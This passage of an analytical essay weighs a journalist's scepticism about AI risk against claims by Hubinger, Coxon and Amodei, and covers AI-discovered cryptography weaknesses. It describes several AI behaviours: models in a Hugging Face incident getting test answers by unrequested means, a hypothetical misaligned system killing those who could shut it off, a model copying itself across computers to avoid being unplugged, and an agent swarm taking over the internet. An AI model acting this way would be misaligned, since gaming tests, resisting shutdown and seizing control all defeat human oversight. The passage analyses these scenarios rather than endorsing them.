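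He has also criticised other journalists' coverage, faulting an Axios story for confusing personal banking agents with rogue AI in bank networks. A personal banking agent acts for one customer, with that customer's permission, and its mistakes should be limited to the accounts it can reach, whereas a rogue system inside a bank's network would have no permission and might reach everybody's accounts. Personal agents carry risks too, but a bank would defend against them differently.

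Collier does think AI can be dangerous. He has warned against militaries relying on language models, because the models make errors. The danger here is that people will trust a system that is worse than they think, which is nearly the opposite of the fear he mocks. This danger does not require the system to be superhuman or to have aims of its own.

### Mass death and extinction

Collier has written that he cannot conceive of AI killing everyone in the next decade, though he grants that a pandemic or the collapse of food and financial systems could cause mass death.

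Philosophers who write about these risks usually draw the line elsewhere. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) includes both extinction and outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) names unrecoverable collapse as one kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. By these definitions, a plague that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a permanent collapse of civilisation would count even if it killed fewer people.

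This makes the disagreement smaller than Collier's tone suggests. The disasters he concedes are possible might also cause civilisation to collapse. Someone could accept everything he says about extinction and still fear an existential catastrophe if they think the survivors would cope badly.

Others do mean extinction, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Fortune (2026) reported that he put the odds of it within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who had resigned over safety. If Hubinger's estimate is only a little above 10%, he still thinks survival is likely. He and Collier may therefore not differ much about what will probably happen, but they do differ about whether the worst case deserves serious planning.

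The best case for Hubinger's side starts from the companies' goal of building AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system pursued a goal that its makers did not intend, the people able to switch it off would be in its way. It might then cause the disasters that Collier accepts are possible. Plagues and famines usually leave survivors because they run their course, but a capable adversary could seek out the survivors and might kill them too.

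The Hugging Face incident gives this argument some support, since the models pursued a goal by means nobody had asked for. But their goal was to get the answers to a test, and Hugging Face detected the models.

Security experts have disputed the later steps. Coxon told CBS News that humans could not unplug a leading model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, which essentially exist only in data centres. His objection is strong if the model would have to hide on home computers, but weaker if it could get into another company's data centre, and it could weaken further if equally capable models come to need less hardware.

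Johnson also described a dispute over an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning". Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, or how the network of hijacked machines would last and escape law enforcement.

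Martin's standard is right for a forecast about the next 12 months. Collier seems to apply something like it to extinction, where it works less well. If a future system were far better than people at planning, people should not expect to be able to describe its plan in advance, though that also makes the fear very hard to test. Collier's view is reasonable as a judgement that extinction by the mid-2030s is unlikely, but his inability to conceive of it is much weaker evidence that it cannot happen.

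### "Zero public evidence"

On 28 November, The Guardian reported that leading AI labs were withholding cryptography findings that might undermine the security of the whole internet. Amid rumours about such findings in late November, Collier remarked that there was "zero public evidence" of them.

If the claim was that AI could break encryption in everyday use, he was right. If it was that AI could find new weaknesses in cryptography at all, there had been public evidence since July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. The lattice papers of 30 November were further evidence that AI could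 find such weaknesses, but they did not contradict Collier's remark if he meant only encryption in everyday use.

On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

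The labs confirmed the central point on 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The labs also defended testing their models in this way, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

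So the labs had been holding back important findings, as rumoured, though Collier was right that the public had no evidence of them. His report that the lattice attack was theoretical is still accurate, but that attack was not the discovery behind the government's warning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent. That reading fits Collier's dislike of hysteria, but it fits less well with any suggestion that the rumours were baseless.

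Outsiders still cannot check the most important claims. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the labs named no affected algorithm and will not publish their methods. Collier's old advice to ask hackers for the technical details would not help a reporter here. The best public sign that the labs believe their own findings is that they have moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption. They had expected to make the switch several years from now, and they now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027.
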